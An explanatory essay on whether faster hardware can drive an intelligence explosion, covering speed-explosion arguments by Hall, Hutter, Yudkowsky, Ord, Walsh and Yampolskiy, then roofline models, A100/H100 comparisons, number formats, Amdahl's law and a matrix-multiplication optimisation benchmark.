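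Williams's result therefore gives no practical way to make do with less memory on a small computer. It is mainly useful for proving that some problems take a long time. If every problem solvable with n squares were also solvable in n^1.9 steps, Williams's method would solve all of them with about n^0.95 squares, apart from a logarithmic factor, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out. Some problems that need only n squares must therefore take nearly n² steps on a multi-tape machine.

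Williams doesn't know how to extend the result to random-access machines in general. A laptop can jump to any address, so one period of its work can depend on many earlier ones, and recording these connections would take too much memory. The method does work if the machine can calculate in advance, with little memory, which addresses it will use at each step. Multiplying two tables of numbers by the school method meets this condition, since the order of the operations doesn't depend on the numbers. Following a chain of pointers doesn't meet it, because the machine has to read each address from the location before it.

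## Speed and architecture in arguments about self-improving machines

One well-known argument about self-improving machines depends entirely on constant-factor speedups, which complexity theorists usually ignore. If computers design faster computers, each doubling of their speed should shorten the wait for the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted more broadly that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes this from a speed explosion, in which only computing resources increase rapidly. Whether a speed explosion would cause an intelligence explosion depends on how far a machine's speed can be separated from its other properties.

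### Hall's sped-up mind

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether any learning machine could keep improving itself without limit. He called this ability universality, by analogy with universal computers, and tried to separate it from processor speed. He reasoned that a difference in speed between Turing-equivalent computers doesn't imply a difference in what they can ultimately do.

He admitted that the distinction is hard to maintain. Citing Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, he predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. It could complete a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A thousandfold gain in ten years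 requires speed to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold and the lifetime's work would take more than a year.

Hall found it hard not to think of such a mind as strictly more powerful than a human one. But he also wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. That question makes sense only if speed is separate from whatever IQ represents.

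### One speed factor for every task

We can make the distinction exact. Let T_old(x) be the time an old machine takes on a task x, and T_new(x) the time a new machine takes. The difference between the machines is separable, on some set of tasks, if there is a single number c such that

T_new(x) = T_old(x)/c

for every task x in the set, when both machines run the same program and have enough memory.

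Suppose this holds for the two laptops with c = 5. The old laptop can then finish in five hours any task in the set that the new one finishes in one, so the new laptop only produces the same results sooner. Speed factors also multiply, so a third laptop three times as fast as the second would be fifteen times as fast as the first on every task in the set.

Timing two tasks can refute separability. If the laptops take 60 and 12 seconds to sort a list but 40 and 20 seconds to compress a video, the ratios are 5 and 2, and no value of c fits both. The difference could still be separable for sorting alone. In arguments about self-improvement, the relevant tasks are those involved in making the next machine.

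The definition also requires both machines to run the same program. Hall's prediction meets this condition because he imagined the same software on faster hardware. Good's machine designs something better than itself, and its successor may well use different methods. If it does, the ratio of their running times can change with the size of the input.

### Memory across generations

Hall's claim about ultimate function is true of Turing machines, which can always use more tape, but not strictly true of laptops, whose memory is finite. On a processor a thousand times as fast, the breadth-first search for the fifteen puzzle would run out of memory at the same point, only a thousand times sooner, so more speed would not solve an instance that doesn't fit in memory.

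The equation for separability can be meaningless when the machines have different amounts of memory. Suppose a run needs 20 gigabytes and neither machine has a disk. The new machine, with 32 gigabytes, finishes the run, but the old one, with 8, never does. T_old(x) is then undefined, so it can't be divided by c.

Universality lets the old machine imitate the new one only if the old machine has enough storage. A successor with one more bit of storage can count through twice as many configurations as the old machine has, and then halt. The old machine, running alone, would have to halt or repeat a configuration before it had imitated the whole count. It can carry out the imitation if its owner adds enough storage to record the successor's configuration, plus a little to keep track of the imitation.

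The extra storage needed grows with each generation. If each new laptop has four times as much memory as the one before, as in the step from 8 to 32 gigabytes, the fifth successor has 8,192 gigabytes. To imitate it, the original laptop would need about 8 terabytes of external storage and would spend much of its time moving data in and out.

Hall described people as feeling like "slow Turing machines with short tapes", and concluded that machines may become faster than us and have more capacity but will differ "quantitatively and not qualitatively". Slowness and a short tape are different limitations. A slow machine eventually gets the same answer as a fast one, but a machine with too little tape can't get it without more tape. Hall's best argument allows for this. He wrote that an individual has limited memory and a limited lifespan, but that there seems to be no upper bound on what the scientific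 community can learn. The community keeps adding libraries and members, so its storage isn't fixed. A person with enough paper could likewise check a million-page proof one line at a time, though it is less clear that they would understand it as a whole.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) uses limited memory to argue against self-improvement. He writes that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record what the model does. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system, so it has to model that too. This is correct for a complete simulation of everything the machine's memory might hold, but designers rarely need one. A 32-gigabyte memory consists of one small circuit repeated billions of times, so its design takes far less space to describe than its possible contents. Engineers can also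 test a part without simulating the whole, and people designed the first laptop without being able to simulate it in their heads.

### The speed explosion

Hutter traces the argument for a speed explosion to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a short version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years and supposes that human-level AIs take over the research. Each doubling then takes two years of work, as measured at the speed of the first such machines:

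1. The first doubling takes two calendar years.
2. The machines now work twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one.
3. After another doubling they need six months, then three months, and so on.

The total time in years is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so n doublings take 4 − 4/2^n years. The machines therefore exceed any given finite speed before the four years are up.

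The argument assumes separability, although it doesn't require any improvement in how the machines think. A doubling of speed has to halve the time for all the work that goes into the next generation, including manufacturing and testing. The argument also assumes that no doubling takes more work than the one before. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the last, it takes r/2 times as much calendar time. With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings take eight years in total instead of four. With r = 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did before the machines took over, and with a larger r progress slows.

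In another case, the work per doubling stays fixed, but each generation also includes a half-year delay that faster thinking can't shorten. A factory might need that long to make the chips.

| Doublings | Speed | Years with no delay | Years with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | just under 4 | 9.0 |
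| 20 | about a million times | just under 4 | 14.0 |

For the tenth doubling, the machines work for about a day and a half and then wait six months for the factory. From then on, speed doubles roughly every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Speed still increases about a thousandfold every five years, but it is finite on every date. The delay has this effect because the designers speed up with each generation but the factory doesn't, so separability fails.

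### Generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord studied such delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one round of feedback the generation time. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and A_n some measure of the machines' ability after that round. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
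- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

The proof has two cases. If the sum is infinite, the machines complete only finitely many rounds by any given date, and each round adds a finite amount. If the sum is finite, they complete infinitely many rounds by the date the sum gives, and by then A has exceeded every level.

Generation times can shrink towards zero without A reaching infinity in a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write out, but it is still finite at every date. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about a hundred years.

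Large gains per round therefore can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold. In his version of the speed explosion, the argument still works if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Many economic models treat improvement as continuous rather than as happening in separate rounds. In a common equation, A grows at the rate k × A^r, and for any r above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. With k = 1, r = 2 and a starting value of 1, that happens at time 1. If each round instead adds A² to A, the first five values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The values grow enormously but remain finite after any number of rounds.

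*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a physical example of how much generation time can matter. In the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because about six per thousand arrived late. If all of them had arrived promptly, the same multiplication would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that he isn't arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence.

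Ord thinks generation times in AI research are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the program that surrounds it in seconds, but that is a small part of the whole system, and the gains would probably run out soon. If generation time reaches a minimum and each round multiplies A by a constant, growth becomes exponential, as in the table. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

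He also notes that many recent models track how efficiently AI uses computation, so they describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He writes that even a system with unlimited effective compute might not excel at tasks where no clean procedure can rate the answers.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, similarly argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, an idea he adapts from the writer Vernor Vinge. He argues that human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting it learn from more data. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the stronger claim that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks.

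If speed can be separated from architecture, a dog sped up a thousandfold does in a day what an ordinary dog does in almost three years. If an ordinary dog wouldn't learn chess in any number of years, the fast one won't either. This supports distinguishing speed from architecture, but it doesn't refute the speed explosion, which starts with machines that can already do the research and only have to do it faster.

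Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He acknowledges evidence that language depends on brain structures that dogs largely lack, but cites people who are missing most of their brain and have nearly normal abilities. He also argues that the Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise speech in real time but could do so if it were sped up, and that a faster thinker would score higher on most IQ tests because they are timed.

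In both examples, speed determines whether the result comes in time to count. A slow processor with a working speech program would eventually produce the same transcript, and a slow thinker might answer every question correctly after the test was over. More speed wouldn't help the 286 run a speech program that needed more than 16 megabytes of memory, the most the chip could address. The argument about training the dog for a long time is speculation, and Yampolskiy says the same of the original argument.

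The two authors also imagine different dogs. Yampolskiy's dog has thousands of years of lessons, while a fast-thinking dog with an ordinary trainer has very few lessons for the amount of thinking it does. If the trainer gives a command every minute, a dog sped up a thousandfold waits what feels like 17 hours for each one. Hutter separates the cases by asking what speeds up:

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent |
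|---|---|
| Agent and environment together | None, unless there is an outside clock |
| Environment only | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it |
| Agent only | More thought for each decision, but less new information to think about |

He compares a faster environment to having colleagues who reply faster. This helps, but there should be a limit to how much information an agent can use without more computing power. He thinks there might also be a limit to how much an agent can get out of a fixed amount of information by thinking longer. The AIs that wait half a year for their chips are in the third row of the table, because they speed up and the factory doesn't.

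Under a deadline, a faster machine can make better decisions. Hutter discusses anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and usually give better answers the longer they run. A chess program with one minute to choose a move looks further ahead on a faster computer, and may find a better move. If each extra half-move of looking ahead takes six times as much work, a thousandfold speedup adds nearly four half-moves. Extra speed doesn't improve play at noughts and crosses, because a simple program already plays perfectly. Hutter notes that on complex learning problems, many algorithms level off below the best possible result however much computation they get.

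Hutter accepts that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, but he concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Part of the difficulty goes away once we state the task exactly. If two computers must each search eight half-moves ahead in a game, we can measure how long each takes and relate the times by a single speed factor. If they must each find the best move they can in a minute, both take a minute, so we have to compare the moves instead. Research is more like the one-minute task, because what a research group achieves in a year depends on how much it can try.

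### Returns on faster designers

A designer who thinks twice as fast won't necessarily produce twice as much improvement. Yudkowsky calls this question one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and use the resulting thought to make further improvements. He outlines three positions, without claiming to settle which is right:

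- **Fizzle.** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. With logarithms to base 2, 1,024 units of effort return 10 units, and adding those 10 to the effort raises the return only to 10.014. Chip makers stop building faster chips because the new ones accomplish little more than the old.
- **Combustion.** AI speeds up research roughly as it speeds up the rest of the economy, and no single system contributes more than a small share. Growth rises gradually to a higher exponential rate.
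- **Explosion.** An AI reinvests its gains in a larger, faster and better-organised mind, which people have never been able to do with their own brains. It begins by rewriting its software or getting access to more existing servers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

The case for an intelligence explosion depends on how long each generation of machine takes to produce the next, as well as on the returns to self-improvement. If the improvements available from software and existing servers ran out early, the AI would have to wait as long as anyone else for new hardware.

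One argument for a fizzle comes from complexity theory. Laying out circuits involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points, and managing memory involves graph colouring. The general forms of these problems are NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most theorists believe no such method exists. Walsh similarly argues that even exponential growth in computing can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster.

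NP-hardness concerns how hard a problem's worst cases become as its size grows, usually when the exact best answer is required. A chip designer needs only a layout that is better than the last one, and engineers have improved chips for decades with methods that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best. Some large instances can also be solved exactly. In 2006, researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a microchip layout problem. Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, but adds that there are limits on how good approximate methods can be. Yampolskiy replies that plenty of solvable problems remain at every level of difficulty.

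NP-hardness is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume doubling the computing power always doubles the improvement, though it doesn't rule out rapid self-improvement. If a search takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold speedup raises the largest n that can be searched in the same time by only about ten.

### Successors in the same computability class

Other arguments use computability, which concerns what machines can compute with unlimited time and memory. The logician Selmer Bringsjord has argued that a machine can't create a successor in a higher class of machines than its own. Whether that is true depends on how we define the classes.

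Whether a machine can build one in a higher class depends on how we define the classes. If machines in a higher class can solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the general halting problem, then the claim that a machine can't build one is correct for any builder that follows computable rules and has no outside help. A Turing machine could imitate the builder and then whatever it built, so the two together can solve only problems that a Turing machine can. But a successor can be far more useful without solving such problems. If we rank machines by memory instead, the claim is false for a builder with a supply of parts. A simple robot with a few dozen states can plug memory modules from a box into a board, and the finished device can have far more states than the robot.

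Yampolskiy reports a related claim, that a Turing machine can't output a machine with greater algorithmic complexity than its own. A machine's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The claim is true, to within a fixed number of bits, for a machine without input, because the machine is itself a program that produces its successor. He also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that when a program keeps rewriting itself, the complexity of version n grows no faster than log n. The original program and the number n are enough to specify version n, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits.

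However, a machine with low complexity can still have great ability. A short program can learn a game by playing against itself, producing gigabytes of network weights. The weights have low algorithmic complexity because the same program could produce them again. But a computer that has stored them can choose a strong move in a second, instead of repeating the training first. A machine that takes in outside data can also gain complexity that its original program didn't have.

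Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then changes itself and solves it. The change was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But "can" has two senses in this argument. Suppose a program would need a hundred years to solve a problem by its present method, but can spend a year writing a better version of itself that solves it in a day. In one sense the original program can solve the problem in a year and a day. The rewrite is still a real improvement, because the new version can solve the next problem of the same kind in a day.

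In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers an agent that can consult a source of answers, A, such as a database. The agent's class contains every yes-or-no problem that some machine with access to A can solve. The agent may rewrite its problem-solving programs, its tests and even its method of improvement, as long as a machine with access to A can carry out every change. Lu proves that any problem the whole process solves is still in the same class. The proof uses one fixed machine that stores the agent's complete state as data, including the method of improvement, and carries out the changes one at a time. A new source of answers can move an agent into a higher class, even if its code stays the same.

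Lu states that the class does not limit running time or memory, and that staying within it does not limit the rate of improvement. For example, an agent might keep a growing table of answers it has already worked out. It could then answer more and more questions quickly without changing class. On a real computer, the table would stop growing when storage ran out.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much performance can vary within one class. Simulated agents learned hidden rules by questioning a teacher that never made mistakes. All asked the same number of questions and ended with no errors, but they differed in how soon they became certain of their answers. After the mix of common inputs changed, an agent that revised how it chose questions was certain of its answers for 50% of inputs, averaged over the learning period, compared with 9% for an agent that kept its old method. A simple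 method that picked the most informative question from the current sample averaged 53% and took about a ninth as long as the self-revising agent.

Results like Bringsjord's and Lu's can't show how fast machines improve, because they don't account for time. The one-tape and two-tape matching machines are in the same computability class, although their running times grow at different rates. The two speed explosions in the table are also in the same class, although one takes four years to reach ten doublings and the other takes nine. Choosing between such forecasts requires knowing how much work each generation takes, how much of that work speeds up, and how long the rest takes.

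Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared. Scientists would need time to develop a theory of mind, engineers would need years to put it into software, and early versions would be full of bugs. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction has held up poorly, since AI systems already help write the code for new ones, as Ord notes. Faster programming shortens one part of developing each generation, but does not by itself reduce the time that factories and physical experiments take.

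## Why hardware generations do not differ by a single speed factor

Faster hardware alone could drive the simplest speed explosion only if each new machine sped up every task by the same factor. Real hardware generations don't meet this condition, because engineers improve some parts of a machine more than others, and different tasks depend on different parts.

### The roofline formula

A processor has to fetch data from memory before it can calculate with them. In some tasks it spends most of its time calculating, and in others it mostly waits for data. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put both limits into one formula:

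attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can pass between main memory and the processor each second. Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves. The attainable rate of calculation rises with operations per byte until it reaches the processor's peak arithmetic rate, then stays constant. The attainable rate is an upper limit, and a badly written program may run far below it.

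Williams and colleagues compared two generations of AMD's Opteron processor. A computer with the older X2 chips had a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second and a peak bandwidth of 15 billion bytes a second. One with the newer X4 chips had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same peak bandwidth, because the X4 fitted the same socket. The formula gives both machines 3.75 billion operations a second on a task with a quarter of an operation per byte, but the newer one is about four times as fast on a task with ten operations per byte.

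Which of two machines is faster can even depend on the task. In the same paper, a computer with Intel Xeon processors had a peak of 75 billion operations a second and a measured bandwidth of 5.9 billion bytes a second. One with IBM Cell processors had a peak of 29 billion operations a second and a bandwidth of 47 billion bytes a second. At a quarter of an operation per byte, the formula gives the Cell machine a limit eight times the Xeon machine's, but with enough operations per byte, the Xeon machine's limit is 2.6 times the Cell machine's.

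### Two generations of AI accelerator

NVIDIA's A100 and its successor, the H100, are AI accelerators, which are chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. They make a good test of the formula because NVIDIA publishes peak rates and bandwidths for both. The peak rates are comparable only if they use the same number format. In BF16, a common format that stores each number in 16 bits, NVIDIA (2021) gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The version with 80 gigabytes of memory on an SXM module has a bandwidth of 2.039 trillion bytes a second.

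For the SXM version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion BF16 operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The operations figure applies only to sparse networks, in which half the weights are zero in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. For ordinary networks, Spheron, a company that rents out these chips, gives 989 trillion. Dividing 1,979 trillion by the A100's figure for ordinary networks, 312 trillion, would overstate the improvement by a factor of two.

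Measured the same way, the H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak arithmetic rate and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) is 3.2 times as fast on the H100. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format, the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. If the chip moves each input and the result only once, it does about 1,365 operations per byte moved, so the peak arithmetic rate sets the limit on both chips.

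Writing text for a single user speeds up by the second factor. A language model that uses all its weights for each token must read all of them from memory each time. Each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the model does one operation per byte read. A model with 30 billion weights has to read 60 gigabytes per token, which takes at least 29 milliseconds on the A100 and 18 on the H100. The A100 could do the arithmetic in a fifth of a millisecond, so reading the weights takes up almost all the time.

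If the chip writes for several users at once, it can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. Two hundred users make 200 operations per byte, if we ignore the data the model stores about each user's text:

| Users served at once | A100 limit (trillion operations a second) | H100 limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 204 | 335 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 312 | 670 | 2.1 |
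| 400 | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |

The model, the program and the two chips are the same in every row, yet the ratio doubles.

The ratio also depends on which H100 someone buys. NVIDIA sells a version on a PCIe card, which plugs into an ordinary server, and another called the NVL. The table compares each with the 80-gigabyte SXM version of the A100, again without sparsity:

| H100 version | Ratio with many operations per byte | Ratio with few |
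|---|---|---|
| SXM | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| NVL | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| PCIe | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Replacing an A100 with the PCIe version of the newer H100 would not speed up text generation for one user. The NVL version of the H100 is slower than the SXM version at large matrix multiplications but faster at generating text for one user.

NVIDIA's own projections for the H100 vary even more, from up to 4 times the A100's performance in training GPT-3 to up to 30 times in running a chatbot with 530 billion weights. Both projections compare groups of chips. In the chatbot comparison, the H100 and A100 clusters also use different networks, so the figure includes the gain from better connections.

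The same two ratios, one of peak arithmetic and one of bandwidth, can be calculated for any pair of chips, such as the H100 and a chip from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell architecture. A single speed factor can fit both tasks limited by arithmetic and tasks limited by bandwidth only if the two ratios are equal.

### Memory capacity as a threshold

The roofline formula assumes that the data fit in the chip's memory. When they fit on one machine but not on the other, the speed ratio between the machines can far exceed the ratios of their arithmetic rates and bandwidths.

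The A100 came with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Both versions have the same peak arithmetic rate, and on SXM modules the larger one has 1.3 times the bandwidth. Suppose each has to write text for one user with a model too large for its memory. It keeps as many weights as it can and fetches the others from the server for every token. The data sheet gives that connection 64 gigabytes a second, which counts both directions, so weights arrive at no more than about 32. If the chip reads its own memory while it waits, and we ignore the space that other data need, the slower of the two transfers sets the time per token:

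| Size of the weights | 40 GB version | 80 GB version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 0.026 seconds | 0.020 seconds | 1.3 |
| 60 GB | 0.63 seconds | 0.029 seconds | 21 |
| 80 GB | 1.25 seconds | 0.039 seconds | 32 |
| 100 GB | 1.9 seconds | 0.63 seconds | 3 |
| 200 GB | 5.0 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 1.3 |

The larger version's advantage is greatest when the model barely fits in its memory. If the model is larger than 80 gigabytes, neither version can hold all the weights, and the advantage shrinks again.

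The owner of the smaller version could also buy a second one and split the model between them. If the model had 60 gigabytes of weights, each would hold 30 gigabytes and read them in 19 milliseconds. If they worked at the same time and exchanged intermediate results quickly, the pair would be faster than a single 80-gigabyte A100.

NVIDIA's reported test results for the two versions fit this account. The larger version was 1.02 times as fast at running the language model BERT-Large, 1.25 times as fast at speech recognition, up to 1.8 times as fast at simulating materials and up to twice as fast at analysing ten terabytes of business data. The last two gains are too big to come from a 1.3-fold difference in bandwidth alone, so the extra capacity probably accounts for much of them. However, NVIDIA chose the tests, and the business-data test was internal.

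### Number formats

A chip can do more operations a second if each operation handles fewer bits. The H100 can use FP8, an 8-bit format that the A100's data sheet doesn't list. Its peak FP8 rate is 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 3,958 trillion with sparsity. Compared with the A100's BF16 rate without sparsity, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast in BF16, 6.3 times as fast in FP8, and 12.7 times as fast in FP8 with sparsity. When both chips use the same format, the ratio of peak rates stays between about 3.2 and 3.5.

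An operation in FP8 doesn't do the same job as one in BF16. These formats are binary versions of scientific notation, so they keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A program that counts by repeatedly adding 1 eventually reaches a number so large that adding 1 and rounding gives the same number back. The count then stops rising:

| Format | Bits per number | H100 peak without sparsity (trillion operations a second) | Count stops at |
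|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 67 | 16,777,216 |
| FP16 | 16 | 989 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 16 | 989 | 256 |
| FP8 (the more precise of two types) | 8 | 1,979 | 16 |

FP16 and BF16 run at the same speed, but FP16 can count higher in steps of one before rounding causes errors, because BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision. AI chips multiply numbers in short formats like these but usually add the products in a longer format, which avoids the worst rounding errors.

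Separability is defined for two machines that run the same program, and a change of number format breaks this condition. Neural networks tolerate much rounding, and NVIDIA says that lower precision on the H100 maintains the accuracy of language models. An engineer who used FP8 to simulate the stresses on a bridge would have less reason to trust the results. The user has to check that the answers are still accurate enough before counting the higher rate as a gain in speed.

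A shorter number format can also reduce the number of chips a model needs. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in BF16, so it needs two 80-gigabyte H100s. In FP8 it takes up only 70 gigabytes and could run on one.

### Amdahl's law

Most recent computers have several processors, or cores, which work at the same time. How much they help depends on how much of a job they can share. Suppose a single core takes 60 seconds to do a job, and for 6 of those seconds each step needs the result of the step before. Ten cores can split the other 54 seconds of work evenly, so the job takes 6 + 5.4 = 11.4 seconds. Ten times as many cores therefore do the job only about 5.3 times as fast.

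Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If N cores can share a fraction p of the work equally, then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

However many cores the laptop has, the 6 sequential seconds remain, so the speedup never reaches 10. A single core that is N times as fast has no such limit, because it shortens the sequential part as well:

| N | Time with N cores | Time with one core N times as fast |
|---|---|---|
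| 10 | 11.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 6.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 6.05 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

A fast core with enough memory can do the work of N slow ones by giving each job a turn, but the reverse isn't always true. The three-bit device that squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder must calculate each number before it can start on the next, so ten of them side by side wouldn't get through the sequence any sooner.

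The law allows a larger speedup when the parallel part of a job grows and the sequential part does not. Suppose the parallel part of the laptop's job becomes ten times as large, while the sequential part still takes 6 seconds. One core then needs 546 seconds and ten cores need 60, a speedup of 9.1 instead of 5.3. The speed ratio between the same two machines has changed because the input is larger.

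Forecasters make the same comparison when they treat a thousand copies of an AI researcher as one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast. If 1% of the research has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies are only 91 times as fast as one, and that figure leaves out the time the copies spend coordinating.

### From plain Python to code fitted to the processor

The comparisons so far have assumed programs that use each machine well, but many programs don't. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that transistors can't get much smaller, and that further gains will have to come mainly from software, algorithms and hardware architecture. To show how much improvement is possible, they multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with a simple Python program, then improved the program in stages. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, the first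 version took seven hours and the last took 0.41 seconds, which is about 60,000 times faster.

Tao Schardl, one of the paper's authors, teaches a version of the experiment with slightly different timings. His lecture for MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists the time at each stage:

| Stage | Time in seconds | Gain over the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
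| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3 |
| Work shared among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the programmer | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The lecture prints 1.4 for the gain from dividing the matrices, but its own times give 2.3.

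Every stage ran on the same computer, which course slides from UC Riverside describe as having two nine-core processors, a clock rate of 2.9 billion cycles a second and a peak of 836 billion operations a second. The slides attribute the first gains to how each language's programs are executed. An interpreter runs the Python program and does a lot of extra work for each multiplication. Java's system translates the program into the processor's own instructions partly during the run, and a C compiler does so beforehand.

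Reordering the loops keeps the same multiplications and additions and changes only the order in which the program accesses memory. The processor fetches data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, and keeps recent ones in a small, fast memory called a cache. C stores the numbers in each row of a matrix next to each other. The original program read the second matrix down its columns, so it jumped 32,768 bytes between numbers and used only 8 bytes of each block before moving on. The reordered program reads along the rows and uses the whole block.

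In the roofline formula, the new order raises the number of operations per byte. Williams and colleagues make the same point about caches, which cut the traffic to main memory when a program uses them well. The number of operations per byte therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on the task.

Sharing the work among 18 cores made the program almost exactly 18 times as fast, because almost no part of matrix multiplication has to run sequentially. Dividing the matrices into smaller and smaller blocks then let each core finish with the data in its cache before fetching more. The last step was to use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Programmers first let the compiler choose these instructions and then wrote them by hand.

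The last version ran 53,292 times as fast as the first and reached about 42% of the machine's peak. FastCode (2024), which publishes the same timings, notes that this version was competitive with Intel's professional library for matrix multiplication, which took 0.41 seconds. Matrix multiplication is unusually well suited to this kind of optimization. In an interview with MIT CSAIL, Charles Leiserson cautioned that most applications can't expect anything close to a 60,000-fold speedup.

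A repeat of the benchmark on a laptop gave quite different ratios, so even the speed advantage of C over Python isn't a fixed number. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), plain C multiplied 1,500-by-1,500 matrices 237 times as fast as Python, and NumPy, a Python library that passes such work to optimised code, was 2,992 times as fast. In Schardl's lecture, plain C was only 18 times as fast as Python. The two experiments used different computers and matrix sizes, and may have used different compiler settings, so the gap has no single explanation.

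The stages also affect what we would conclude about new hardware. Suppose a successor to the test machine had the same clock rate, twice as many cores and vector instructions that handled twice as many numbers. The Python program uses one core and no vector instructions for its arithmetic, so it would run no faster. The version that shares its loops among the cores might run twice as fast, and the last version might run four times as fast if memory could supply the data quickly enough. A tester could honestly report that the new machine was no faster, twice as fast or four times as fast, because each figure would describe a program and a machine together.

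A fair comparison of two machines has to state at least which program each one ran and how well that program suited the machine. How to divide speed gains between hardware and software is a separate problem.

### Clock rate and memory scaled together

One kind of upgrade does produce a single speed factor. Suppose an engineer takes a finished design and makes everything in it run c times as fast, including the processor's clock, the caches, the main memory and the connections between them. If P is the old peak arithmetic rate, B the old bandwidth and I the number of operations per byte, the new limit is

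the smaller of cP and cB × I = c × the smaller of P and B × I.

The speedup is c at every arithmetic intensity I, so it is the same for matrix multiplication and for generating text for one user. The roofline formula gives only upper limits on performance, but the actual running time also falls by a factor of c, because the new machine does the same work in each clock cycle and only the cycles are shorter. Even an inefficient Python program runs c times faster, as does the sequential part of a job on many cores.

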